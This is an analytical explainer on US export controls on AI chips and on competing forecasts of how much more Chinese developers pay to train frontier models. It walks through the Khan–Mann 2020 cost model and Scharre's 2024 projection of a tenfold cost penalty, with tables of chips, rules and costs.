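# Forecasts of the US–China gap in AI training cost under chip export controls, and how far they depend on compute growth

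## What a training cost gap is and what the chip controls restrict

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), along with the machines and components needed to make them. One purpose is to make it harder for Chinese companies to train frontier models, which are trained with about as much computation as the largest models of their time. Some researchers estimate how much more a Chinese developer must pay for the same training run (ten times as much by 2027, according to a 2024 projection). Others estimate how much less computing power China will have in total. Their estimates differ widely, partly because they assume different rates of growth in computing and partly because they measure different things.

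### How a training run turns chips into computation

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve the model's predictions on its training data. This takes simple arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number a training run needs is its training compute. AI chips are processors designed to do very many of these operations in parallel. The H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022, can do about 10^15 per second at its peak in 16-bit arithmetic. Real runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The share of the peak that a run achieves is called utilisation.

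The cost of a run then follows from a short formula:

cost = training compute ÷ (price-performance × chip lifetime × utilisation) + energy and buildings

Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Multiplying it by the chip's working life in seconds and by utilisation gives the total number of useful operations per dollar.

A hypothetical training run of 10^26 operations on H100s would cost $69 million in hardware, assuming 40% utilisation. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that keeps data on AI hardware, gives the H100's launch price as $34,000 and finds that leading chips stay in use for frontier training for a median of 3.9 years after release. Over that period, each dollar spent on an H100 yields about 1.45 × 10^18 operations. Epoch AI's range for individual chip designs is 2.3 to 4.5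 years, which would put the cost of the run between $60 million and $117 million. A developer who cannot replace old chips may keep them running for longer, which spreads their price over more operations and offsets some of the disadvantage.

The formula includes the cost of the chips only for the part of their life that the run uses up. To finish in 100 days, the developer needs about 29,000 H100s, which cost nearly $1 billion to buy. That is fourteen times the formula's figure for the same run. People call both figures "the cost of training" a model.

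Energy is a smaller part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that a single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so the 29,000 chips use about 70 million kilowatt-hours in 100 days. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is under $6 million, before cooling and buildings. Old chips need more electricity for the same work, but this has little effect on the relative cost gap between two developers. Epoch AI finds that computation per watt has been doubling every 2.7 years and computation per dollar every 2.5 years, so a developer confined to old chips overpays for electricity in roughly the same proportion as for hardware.

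### Hardware terms and doubling times

A doubling time is how long a quantity growing at a constant rate takes to double. If the price-performance of chips doubles every 2.5 years, it rises by about 32% a year. Suppose one developer buys each new generation of chips, while another can buy only chips released up to a cut-off year, and prices are otherwise the same for both. Then t years after the cut-off, the second developer pays 2^(t/2.5) times as much as the first for the same computation, or twice as much after 2.5 years and four times as much after five.

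The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which varies with the chips being compared. Epoch AI gives 2.5 years as the trend since the early 2010s. In the same overview, it notes that Nvidia's H100, from 2022, does seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the P100, from 2016, a doubling about every 1.5 years. At that pace, a five-year cut-off makes computation about ten times as expensive, rather than four times.

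Part of the difference probably comes from number formats. A chip can do arithmetic on numbers stored in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and halving the precision roughly doubles its speed. The P100 has no equivalent to the H100's fast 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI judges that developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025, since common formats have already shrunk to 8 or 4 bits. If so, a forecast that extends the faster trend assumes a gain that chip designers can't repeat many more times.

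The other long-run source of improvement is the process node, a generation of chip manufacturing named in nanometres. A smaller number means denser transistors, and so more arithmetic per chip and per watt. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. It relies on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines for its most advanced nodes, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them.

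Most leading AI chips also use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers beside the processor to feed it data quickly. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it.

To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, usually by peak 8-bit speed. This is convenient but crude, because peak speed doesn't reflect differences in memory. Nvidia's H200 counts as exactly one H100, even though its larger and faster memory makes it quicker at many real tasks.

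### Three measures of the gap

The cost penalty is what a restricted developer pays for a given amount of training compute divided by what an unrestricted developer pays. The dollar gap is the difference between those two costs. The compute gap is the total computing power held or acquired in the United States divided by the total in China. These three measures can diverge.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
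|---|---|---|
| Frontier run, unrestricted developer | $100 million | $500 million |
| Same run, restricted developer | $300 million | $1,000 million |
| Cost penalty | 3 | 2 |
| Dollar gap | $200 million | $500 million |
| US computing power (H100-equivalents) | 8 million | 40 million |
| Chinese computing power (H100-equivalents) | 1 million | 5 million |
| Compute gap | 8 | 8 |

Between the two years, frontier training runs grow tenfold, while the price of computation halves for the unrestricted developer and falls by two thirds for the restricted one. The cost penalty therefore shrinks, the dollar gap more than doubles, and the compute gap stays the same. A reader could cite the shrinking penalty as evidence that the controls were failing, or the growing dollar gap as evidence that they were working.

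For the purchases of any one year, the compute gap equals the cost penalty multiplied by the ratio of American to Chinese spending. A country that spends much less can have a large compute gap even with no cost penalty, so a gap in total computing power is not by itself evidence that the controls caused it.

The relation also assumes that buyers can get as many chips as they are willing to pay for. Under export controls this is often false, and the penalty then depends on which seller's price is used. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person familiar with the market as saying that by the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. A penalty calculated from Nvidia's list prices would not include this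 increase.

### Controls on finished chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules. Before October 2022, its measures targeted chip-making equipment and particular companies. The rule it issued that month was the first to cover advanced AI chips as a class.

The Bureau rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by how many bits each number uses. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, so a chip scores about the same in any number format. The 2022 rule required a licence for chips that exceeded limits on both TPP and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market that stayed within one of the two limits. The table gives rounded figures from Nvidia's specifications.

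| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) | Position for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | 900 | Licence required since October 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 400 | Made for the 2022 limits; caught by the October 2023 rule |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3,350 | 400 | Made for the 2022 limits; caught by the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | 900 | Made for the 2023 limits; licence required since April 2025 |
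| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | 900 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |

The A800 and H800 kept the full arithmetic speed of the chips they replaced, the A100 and H100, but had slower links between chips. In the cost formula, slower links don't change price-performance but can reduce utilisation, because thousands of chips training one model must constantly exchange results. This was a fairly mild handicap. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the link-speed test and set limits on processing power alone. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), a trade-law summary, describes the package, which took effect on 17 November 2023, as closing loopholes in the earlier rule.

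Nvidia's next version, the H20, has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth, which makes it poor value for training but quite good for running trained models. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

In December 2025 President Trump went further and agreed to sales of the H200, a chip with the H100's full speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, sets the terms. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The exporter must certify, among other things, that US customers will face no delay and that the sales will not divert foundry capacity from chips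 for American users. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the amount US customers have received. An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States before export.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. Chips made in Taiwan therefore had to pass through the United States on their way to China, which let the US government collect a 25% tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

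### Owning chips abroad and renting them

A Chinese company can also use American chips outside China. The law has been fairly strict about ownership. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the November 2023 licence requirement covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate.

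The controls did not cover renting computing capacity through the cloud. The Bureau had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing such capacity was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this gap in the controls to those opinions. A Chinese developer that needed a licence to own a cluster in Malaysia could lease time on the same machines from someone else without one.

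The Bureau narrowed this opening with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China more than 12 million TPP in total. The same limit applies across data centres linked to work as one. Each H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 of them. That leaves room for ordinary cloud business but essentially none for frontier training, since the invented run above, which took 29,000 chips 100 days, would take 760 chips more than ten years.

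The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. Commerce considers chips sent to these five countries more likely than usual to be diverted to China.

The practical effect is still unclear. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027, a 90-day period, to obtain a licence, and the Bureau is taking public comments until 19 January. Technopolis News reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027. Nvidia's licensed sales of H200-generation chips to China were $2.4 billion in its latest quarter. If Jefferies is even roughly right, the offshore route was worth several times as much as direct sales, and any estimate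 of the compute gap that counts only chips on Chinese soil leaves out a large amount of compute.

Smuggling adds more compute, but the amount is hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

### Controls on making chips

Separate rules restrict China's ability to produce its own AI chips. The October 2022 and October 2023 rules covered chip-making equipment as well as chips. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make much of this equipment, have their own controls, and no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines may be exported to China. Without EUV, Chinese manufacturers must reach advanced nodes with older machines and more steps, which raises costs and spoils more chips.

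In December 2024 the United States extended the controls to HBM sold as a separate component. The new restriction did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so the H20 could still be exported to China with its HBM, but a Chinese chip designer could not buy the same memory for its own product.

The remaining route is for a Chinese company to design an advanced chip and have a foundry such as TSMC manufacture it, perhaps through an intermediary. Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that an advanced logic chip from a designer without approved status is a restricted data-centre chip, unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways to do so. Because of such upstream controls, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes its Ascend processors through a separate manufacturing chain.

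The two sets of controls affect a forecast differently. Limits on finished chips determine which foreign hardware a Chinese developer can buy this year, and Washington has reversed them within months. Limits on equipment and memory determine the price and quantity of Chinese-made chips. These limits take effect slowly, and if they were lifted, a new factory would still take years to build. A forecast that assumes a fixed cut-off year for all chips treats both sets of limits as permanent, but the record since 2025 does not support that assumption for finished chips.

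### The position in December 2026

The January 2026 rule still permits H200 sales to China case by case, but there may now be hardly any. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported on 18 November that Nvidia had stopped shipping chips of this generation to China. The company's newer Blackwell chips exceed the limits for case-by-case review and remain under a presumption of denial.

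Beijing had been holding back H200 imports for months before Nvidia stopped. A US official told Congress in mid-July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August under Chinese import licences. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. According to an account in the November Reuters report in AsiaOne, China might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, for training only. Officials wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese processors.

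According to two unnamed people cited in the same report, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At roughly the H100's launch price, the $2.4 billion of quarterly sales in those accounts would pay for about 70,000 chips. Either most of the stockpile had not yet been counted as sold, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

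Chinese companies are still buying weaker chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export limits, at a combined list price above $35 billion. These orders may matter more for estimates of China's total computing power than everything that has happened with the H200.

Congress may soon put part of this regime into law. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes three chip measures, and the House could vote within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The best known of the proposals behind these measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip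 Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Senate proposals listed in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) also include tracking chips to prevent diversion and compelling allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. Only the proposal on allies bears on China's ability to make chips, and it would cover the equipment that Chinese factories can still buy from those allies.

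## The 2020 estimate of what older chips cost to run

In April 2020, two and a half years before the first rule on AI chips, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann argued that a country without leading chips could not afford frontier AI. Their report *AI Chips*, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, estimated that older AI chips cost at least ten times as much to use as new ones, mainly because old chips use so much electricity. They concluded that this made cutting-edge development without the newest chips "virtually impossible". American and allied companies controlled nearly all the factories that could make such chips, and Khan (2020), in a shorter companion brief, *Why AI Chips Matter*, thought that coordinated controls could keep China from producing them for at least a decade. The 2024 projection of a tenfold cost penalty cites this work.

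### The cost model

Khan and Mann compared the cost of making and running the same chip at different process nodes. 3DTested's *TSMC's Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed* describes their reference chip as an imaginary 5 nm processor with 90.7 billion transistors and an area of 610 mm², the same as Nvidia's P100. They estimated what TSMC would charge for this chip at each older node, then added the costs of design, packaging, testing and the electricity to run it.

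Khan and Mann based their estimate of the foundry price on TSMC's accounts. Chips are made on wafers, silicon discs 300 mm across, and making each wafer uses up some of the value of the factory and its machines. They estimated this capital cost per wafer for each node and multiplied it by about four to cover other costs and profit. Dividing the result by the number of chips per wafer gives the price of one chip.

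| Node | Mass production began | Capital used per wafer | Wafer price | Price of reference chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | $411 | about $1,650 | about $2,400 |
| 16/12 nm | 2015 | $993 | $3,984 | $331 |
| 10 nm | 2017 | $1,494 | $5,992 | $274 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $2,330 | $9,346 | $233 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $4,235 | $16,988 | $238 |

The two approximate prices for 90 nm were reconstructed using the same fourfold multiple and the density of 1.45 million transistors per square millimetre given in *Nanomodular Electronics* (2023). That work gives $411 and $4,235 as the full cost of manufacturing a wafer, but the second figure, and presumably the first, covers only capital costs.

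Newer wafers cost far more but hold so many more transistors that the cost per chip falls, though it stops falling at 7 nm. Including design, packaging and testing, the 5 nm chip costs $426 to produce, according to Futu News' *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?*. After the wafer cost and $80 for packaging and testing, $108 is left for design. The same article cites an estimate of $476 million for designing a 5 nm chip, which would take sales of more than 4 million chips to recover at $108 each. A Chinese designer who sold half a million would have to recover about $950 per chip in design costs, more than twice the $426 total.

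The model's best-known result is that leading-node chips are about 33 times as cost-effective as trailing-node ones over their working life. This compares the two ends of the table, 5 nm and 90 nm, which are sixteen years apart. Khan's brief gives a more cautious estimate that "state-of-the-art" chips are at least ten times as cost-effective as older ones over three years. But Khan counts anything at 16 nm or below as state-of-the-art. By that definition, SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's AI chips on a 7 nm-class process, already produces state-of-the-art chips.

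In one respect, the model understates the cost of using old chips. At 90 nm the reference chip would cover about 62,500 mm², most of a wafer, but lithography machines can print only about 830 mm² at a time. A real developer would need about 75 separate chips plus the links between them, and the model leaves out the cost of those links.

### How electricity produces the 33-fold figure

The total penalty is a weighted average of two ratios:

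penalty = (1 − e) × P + e × E

Here P is the older chip's production cost divided by the newer chip's, E is the older chip's electricity use divided by the newer chip's for the same work, and e is electricity's share of the newer chip's lifetime cost. For a 90 nm chip compared with a 5 nm chip, P is about 10, so E must be more than 33 for the average to reach 33. If electricity is half the newer chip's lifetime cost, E must be 56. Whatever the value of e, electricity must make up at least 70% of the 90 nm chip's lifetime cost.

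The doubtful part is e, because Khan and Mann count a chip at its production cost and buyers pay far more. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip that draws 1,000 watts uses about $2,100 of electricity in three years. That is five times the $426 production cost in the model but only 6% of the H100's launch price of $34,000.

Data on real systems also suggest that energy is a small share of the cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) finds that energy averaged 9% of the combined cost of hardware and energy. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) puts electricity at roughly 10% of the lifetime cost of an A100, a 7 nm chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer as of March 2025, has $7 billion of hardware and a power demand of 300 megawatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost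 about $630 million over three years, or 8% of the combined cost. If e is 10% and P and E keep the same values, the penalty falls from 33-fold to about 15-fold.

Khan and Mann's way of counting has some merit. When a Chinese lab buys from Huawei, the profit stays in China, and a government weighing the national cost might reasonably leave it out. But the 2020 model also omits the rest of the server and the networking, which are real costs and make up 46% of the total in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. For Chinese-made chips, a fair value of e is probably between a tenth and a half.

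The production costs also have problems, but correcting them would make the penalty larger. Jones, who sells rival cost models, objects in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (2020) that Khan and Mann used the same margins for every node and an unrealistic rate of depreciation. TSMC writes off its machines over five years and its buildings over ten, so its 90 nm machines and buildings were fully written off by 2020. Jones concludes that the model's wafer prices are too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm. Using the unofficial prices in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers*, which are $2,000 at 90 nm and $16,000 at 5 nm, raises P from 10 to about 13.

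A 2026 paper still cites the 33-fold estimate. In *compute is not a commodity*, a commentary on that paper, Buteau warns against treating the estimate as a constant, since it depends on the reference design, utilisation and the price of electricity. It depends even more on the nodes being compared.

### The penalty at 7 nm

The relevant comparison now is between SMIC's 7 nm class and TSMC's 4 nm and 3 nm classes. The 4 nm class is a refinement of 5 nm, so the 2020 prices give a first approximation. At those prices, the 7 nm chip is $5 cheaper than the 5 nm one. TSMC advertises 30% lower power for 5 nm at the same speed, so the 7 nm chip uses about 1.4 times as much electricity. The penalty therefore lies between 1.0 and 1.4 for any value of e.

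Even this may understate the cost of the newer process. A contributor to the forum thread *Cost of advanced chip manufacture* notes that Khan and Mann assumed 78% more transistors per unit of area at 5 nm than at 7 nm, when the gain for logic circuits is closer to 52%. On-chip memory shrinks even less, and *Exstill* (2026) cites an estimate of about 13% for the same step. At a 52% gain, the 5 nm chip would cost about $279, a fifth more than the 7 nm one.

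*Defying Moore*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, gives other estimates of cost and power, which extend to 3 nm. The second and third rows below use these estimates.

| Older against newer node | P (production) | E (electricity) | Penalty if e = 10% | Penalty if e = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm against 5/4 nm, 2020 prices | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 7 nm against 5/4 nm, *Communications* estimates | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
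| 7 nm against 3 nm, *Communications* estimates | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 7 nm against 3 nm, high case | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The estimates in *Defying Moore* include no power saving between 5 nm and 3 nm, which seems too pessimistic about the newer node. The high case adds a further 30% saving and uses the lower of the unofficial prices for a 3 nm wafer, $18,000, compared with $10,000 for a 7 nm wafer. Even with these assumptions, the penalty is only 1.8. Later nodes may not raise P much further, because the cost of a transistor has stopped falling. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, finds that this cost was nearly flat at the leading edge for years and is now rising at 2 nm.

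All these figures are calculated as if SMIC could make a 7 nm chip as cheaply as TSMC, but it surely can't, since it has no EUV machines. The extra cost is uncertain, but it would have to be large to bring the penalty back up to Khan and Mann's estimate. In the second row, with e at 10%, SMIC's cost per working chip would have to be about nine times TSMC's for the penalty to reach ten. A large penalty today is therefore more likely to come from the difficulty of making the chips than from the electricity they use.

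It could also come from chip design. Epoch AI found that the H100 delivers seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the P100, a 16 nm chip, but newer nodes account for only part of that gain. *Defying Moore* puts the fall in cost per transistor over roughly the same change of node at a factor of only 2.2. Faster transistors explain some of the rest, but much of it came from smaller number formats and circuits specialised for AI, both of which a designer can use on an old process.

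### Specialised chips at 12 nm

*Defying Moore* takes this idea furthest, claiming that a specialised 12 nm chip can match Nvidia's 5 nm-class H100. It first estimates how much a newer node helps if the design stays the same. It divides a program's running time into arithmetic, memory transfers, and delays in small operations that a chip can't run in parallel. A newer node speeds up each part by a different factor.

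Going from 12 nm to 3 nm, 6.7 times as much arithmetic circuitry fits in the same area and runs about 2.2 times as fast, so arithmetic speeds up 14.5-fold. Memory bandwidth gains nothing, because it depends on the memory attached to the chip. For language models, the researchers put arithmetic at 64% of running time and the small delays at 10%, which leaves 26% for memory. If the delays shorten by a factor of 2.6, the overall gain is

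1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9

The same method gives a 1.45-fold gain in speed per chip from 7 nm to 3 nm. A 3 nm wafer costs about 1.55 times as much as a 7 nm one by the article's estimates, so the older node gives slightly more speed per dollar of silicon. But a developer using 7 nm chips needs 1.45 times as many, each with its own memory and share of servers and networking. These cost much more than the silicon, so they raise the overall cost penalty towards 1.45, which is well within the range in the table.

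The share of time spent on memory keeps these gains low. The 64% share for arithmetic comes from BERT, a 2018 language model. Frontier training may well spend more of its time on arithmetic because its matrix multiplications are very large. At 90% arithmetic and 10% memory, the gain from 12 nm to 3 nm would be 6.2 instead of 2.9. The calculation also uses the same memory bandwidth for both chips. A 12 nm chip could technically have that bandwidth, but US rules now stop Chinese designers from buying the high-bandwidth memory they would need.

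The researchers then designed a 12 nm chip, Galileo, to see how far specialisation could make up for the older manufacturing process. It leaves out general-purpose features that take up space on Nvidia's processors, and it sends data to each core before the core needs it, so that less of the arithmetic hardware sits idle. They simulated two versions and compared them with Nvidia's published results on MLPerf, a standard set of AI benchmarks.

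| | Version matched to the A100 (7 nm) | Version matched to the H100 (5 nm class) |
|---|---|---|
| Area, Galileo / Nvidia | 498 / 840 mm² | 830 / 840 mm² |
| Memory, Galileo / Nvidia | 16 / 40 GB | 32 / 80 GB |
| Average training speed relative to Nvidia | 2.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Training work per unit of energy relative to Nvidia | 6 times | 3 times |

If manufactured chips matched these results, the 2020 energy argument would no longer hold, since the chip on the older node would use a third of the electricity. But the results compare simulations of Galileo with measurements of working products. Despite the average result, the larger Galileo was also slower than the H100 at BERT training, the test closest to today's models. The researchers attribute this to the H100's 8-bit arithmetic, which Galileo could adopt too.

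The more serious omission for frontier training is scale, because the study covers only training on a single machine. A developer using chips with 32 GB of memory would have to spread a large model over more of them, which increases the data they must exchange. The researchers also call software a significant hurdle. A company with access to 3 nm could specialise its chips too, which would return the gap to roughly the 2.9 in the researchers' own model. Galileo is good evidence that advanced AI is possible on older nodes, but much weaker evidence about its relative cost.

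### What cheaper Chinese electricity changes

If Chinese electricity costs a fraction p of the American price, the last term of the penalty formula becomes e × E × p. A 7 nm chip uses about 1.4 times as much electricity as a 4 nm chip, so an electricity price 30% lower is enough to cancel the difference in running costs.

The effect on the total again depends on e. If power in China costs half as much as in the United States and e is 50%, the penalty in the second row of the table falls from 1.3 to just below 1, making the older chip cheaper to own. With e at 10%, it falls only from 1.2 to 1.1, and even free electricity would leave it at about 1.07. The 90 nm chip would still be far too expensive, with its penalty falling from 33 to 19 if e is 50%. Cheap power therefore can't make up for a large penalty that comes from hardware. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*,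 which compares whole data centres, still concludes that American ones are much more cost-efficient.

The quantity of power may matter more than its price. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading system in June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts if past growth continues, even though computation per watt has been improving by 34% a year. A developer whose chips stayed at the efficiency of March 2025 would need more than 40 gigawatts to match that system. Cheap electricity would help such a developer little unless China could also build the power stations and grid connections in time.

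## The 2024 projection of a tenfold cost penalty by 2027

By 2027, a developer who has to use older, export-compliant chips could pay roughly ten times as much as an unrestricted one for the same training run. Scharre (2024) made this projection in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Most of the work is about how large and expensive frontier models will become and how governments might regulate them. The forecast for restricted developers takes about five pages.

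The figure matches the lower estimate in Khan's 2020 brief, but Scharre reached it by a different method. He extended two historical trends, the growth of training compute and the improvement in price-performance, and calculated the costs of a developer who gets none of the hardware improvement. His method leaves out process nodes and electricity.

### Inputs and the growth of training costs

Scharre took four inputs from Epoch AI. The ranges are 90% intervals for GPT-4 and 95% intervals for the doubling times.

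| Input | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of GPT-4's final training run, 2022 | $50 million | $30–90 million |
| GPT-4's training compute | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.1–3.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Doubling time of training compute, largest models | 7.0 months | 5.7–8.6 months |
| Doubling time of price-performance | 2.1 years | 1.6–2.91 years |

The price-performance figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), a study of 47 AI accelerators. The figure applies to graphics processors (GPUs) used for machine learning. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* gives a doubling time of 2.5 years for GPUs in general.

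GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, used about ten times as much compute as the median large model of its time. A projection that starts from GPT-4 therefore tracks the most expensive training run in the world, which will cost far more than a typical large one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost of training GPT-4 at $100 million, though that may include earlier experiments. The starting cost matters less than the growth rates. If GPT-4 cost twice as much as Scharre assumed, every later projected cost doubles too, but an error in a growth rate compounds each year.

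Few developers publish their costs, so Scharre had to infer how fast costs were growing. Training compute grows because developers spend more and because each dollar buys more computation. Taking away the hardware improvement therefore leaves the growth in spending. In orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, the calculation is

0.516 (compute) − 0.143 (price-performance) = 0.373 (cost)

Compute was growing by a factor of 3.28 a year and price-performance by a factor of 1.39. Cost was therefore growing by a factor of 2.36 a year (3.28 divided by 1.39), or doubling every 9.7 months.

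A direct measurement two months later was very close to this. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimated the cost of 41 frontier models from chip-hours and hardware prices. It found that costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

Even so, the two projections for 2027 are far apart. Scharre projects that a frontier training run will cost $3.6 billion in 2027, while *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* projects about $1 billion by the start of that year. Most of the difference comes from the starting dates. Scharre starts in 2022, when GPT-4's training ended, and counts five full years of growth. The later study starts from GPT-4's publication in March 2023 and counts fewer than four. Its starting cost is also lower, at $40 million. When costs more than double every year, starting a year earlier or later changes the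 result more than a fairly large error in the starting cost.

### What earlier projections got wrong about compute growth

The 7.0-month doubling time was new when Scharre used it, and earlier projections had relied on very different rates. In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months, and thought the trend could continue for several more years. The estimate rested on only about 15 data points, according to Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*.

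In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) calculated what this growth would cost, starting from $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from Google's DeepMind. If compute doubled every 3.5 months and became ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, the cost of the largest training run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. It would reach $20 billion, which Carey took as the limit for a private company, within about 3.5 to 4.5 years.

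Compute grew much more slowly than Carey's trend of doubling every 3.5 months. GPT-4 used about 130 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, or seven doublings, which would have taken two years on that trend but took at least four. The trend implied that a run would cost between $7 billion and $35 billion by mid-2022, whereas GPT-4 cost about $50 million. Carey's main conclusion, that such growth could not last, was correct, but Carey mistakenly treated 3.5 months as the current doubling time.

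In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) made a similar argument using the same trend and more data. They wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Yet by their own figures, GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted for its release date. For the end of 2021, the trend predicted a training run about four times as large as GPT-4's, which did not finish until 2022.

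If Lohn and Musser's trend continued, the largest training run would cost more than the US economy produces in a year by June 2026 if the price of computation stayed constant, or by May 2027 if price-performance doubled every two years. They used this absurd result to show that growth had to slow, and suspected that it already had. Growth did slow, but less than they expected. They thought progress would soon have to come from more modest increases in compute, but with a doubling time of 7.0 months, compute still grows more than tenfold every two years.

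The next projection erred in the other direction. In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), Ben Cottier found that the cost of the largest runs had been growing by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or doubling every 18 months. Two very large early systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, flattened the trend line, and the data ended in mid-2022, before GPT-4's release.

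Scharre used the same subtraction as Cottier with newer inputs. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2022 that compute for large models was doubling about every ten months, and in 2023 they revised this to 7.0 months. The revision accounts for most of the change in the doubling time of cost from 18 months to 9.7. But Cottier had allowed for some of the bias in the data by starting the forecast at $380 million in 2025. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, that grows to about $950 million in 2027. This is very close to the later measured trend because the high starting point made up for the slow growth, at least for a few years.

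### From hardware improvement to a tenfold penalty

Scharre holds the restricted developer's price-performance at its 2020 level, while the unrestricted developer's keeps doubling every 2.1 years. The penalty is then:

penalty = 2^((year − 2020)/2.1)

Scharre doesn't state this formula, but it reproduces the figures he gives. The table combines it with a frontier training run cost that starts at $50 million in 2022 and doubles every 9.7 months.

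| Year | Frontier run, latest chips | Cost penalty | Same run, restricted developer | Dollar gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $50 million | 1.9 | $97 million | $47 million |
| 2024 | $280 million | 3.7 | $1.0 billion | $760 million |
| 2025 | $660 million | 5.2 | $3.4 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 2026 | $1.5 billion | 7.2 | $11 billion | $9.6 billion |
| 2027 | $3.6 billion | 10.1 | $37 billion | $33 billion |
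| 2028 | $8.6 billion | 14.0 | $120 billion | $112 billion |

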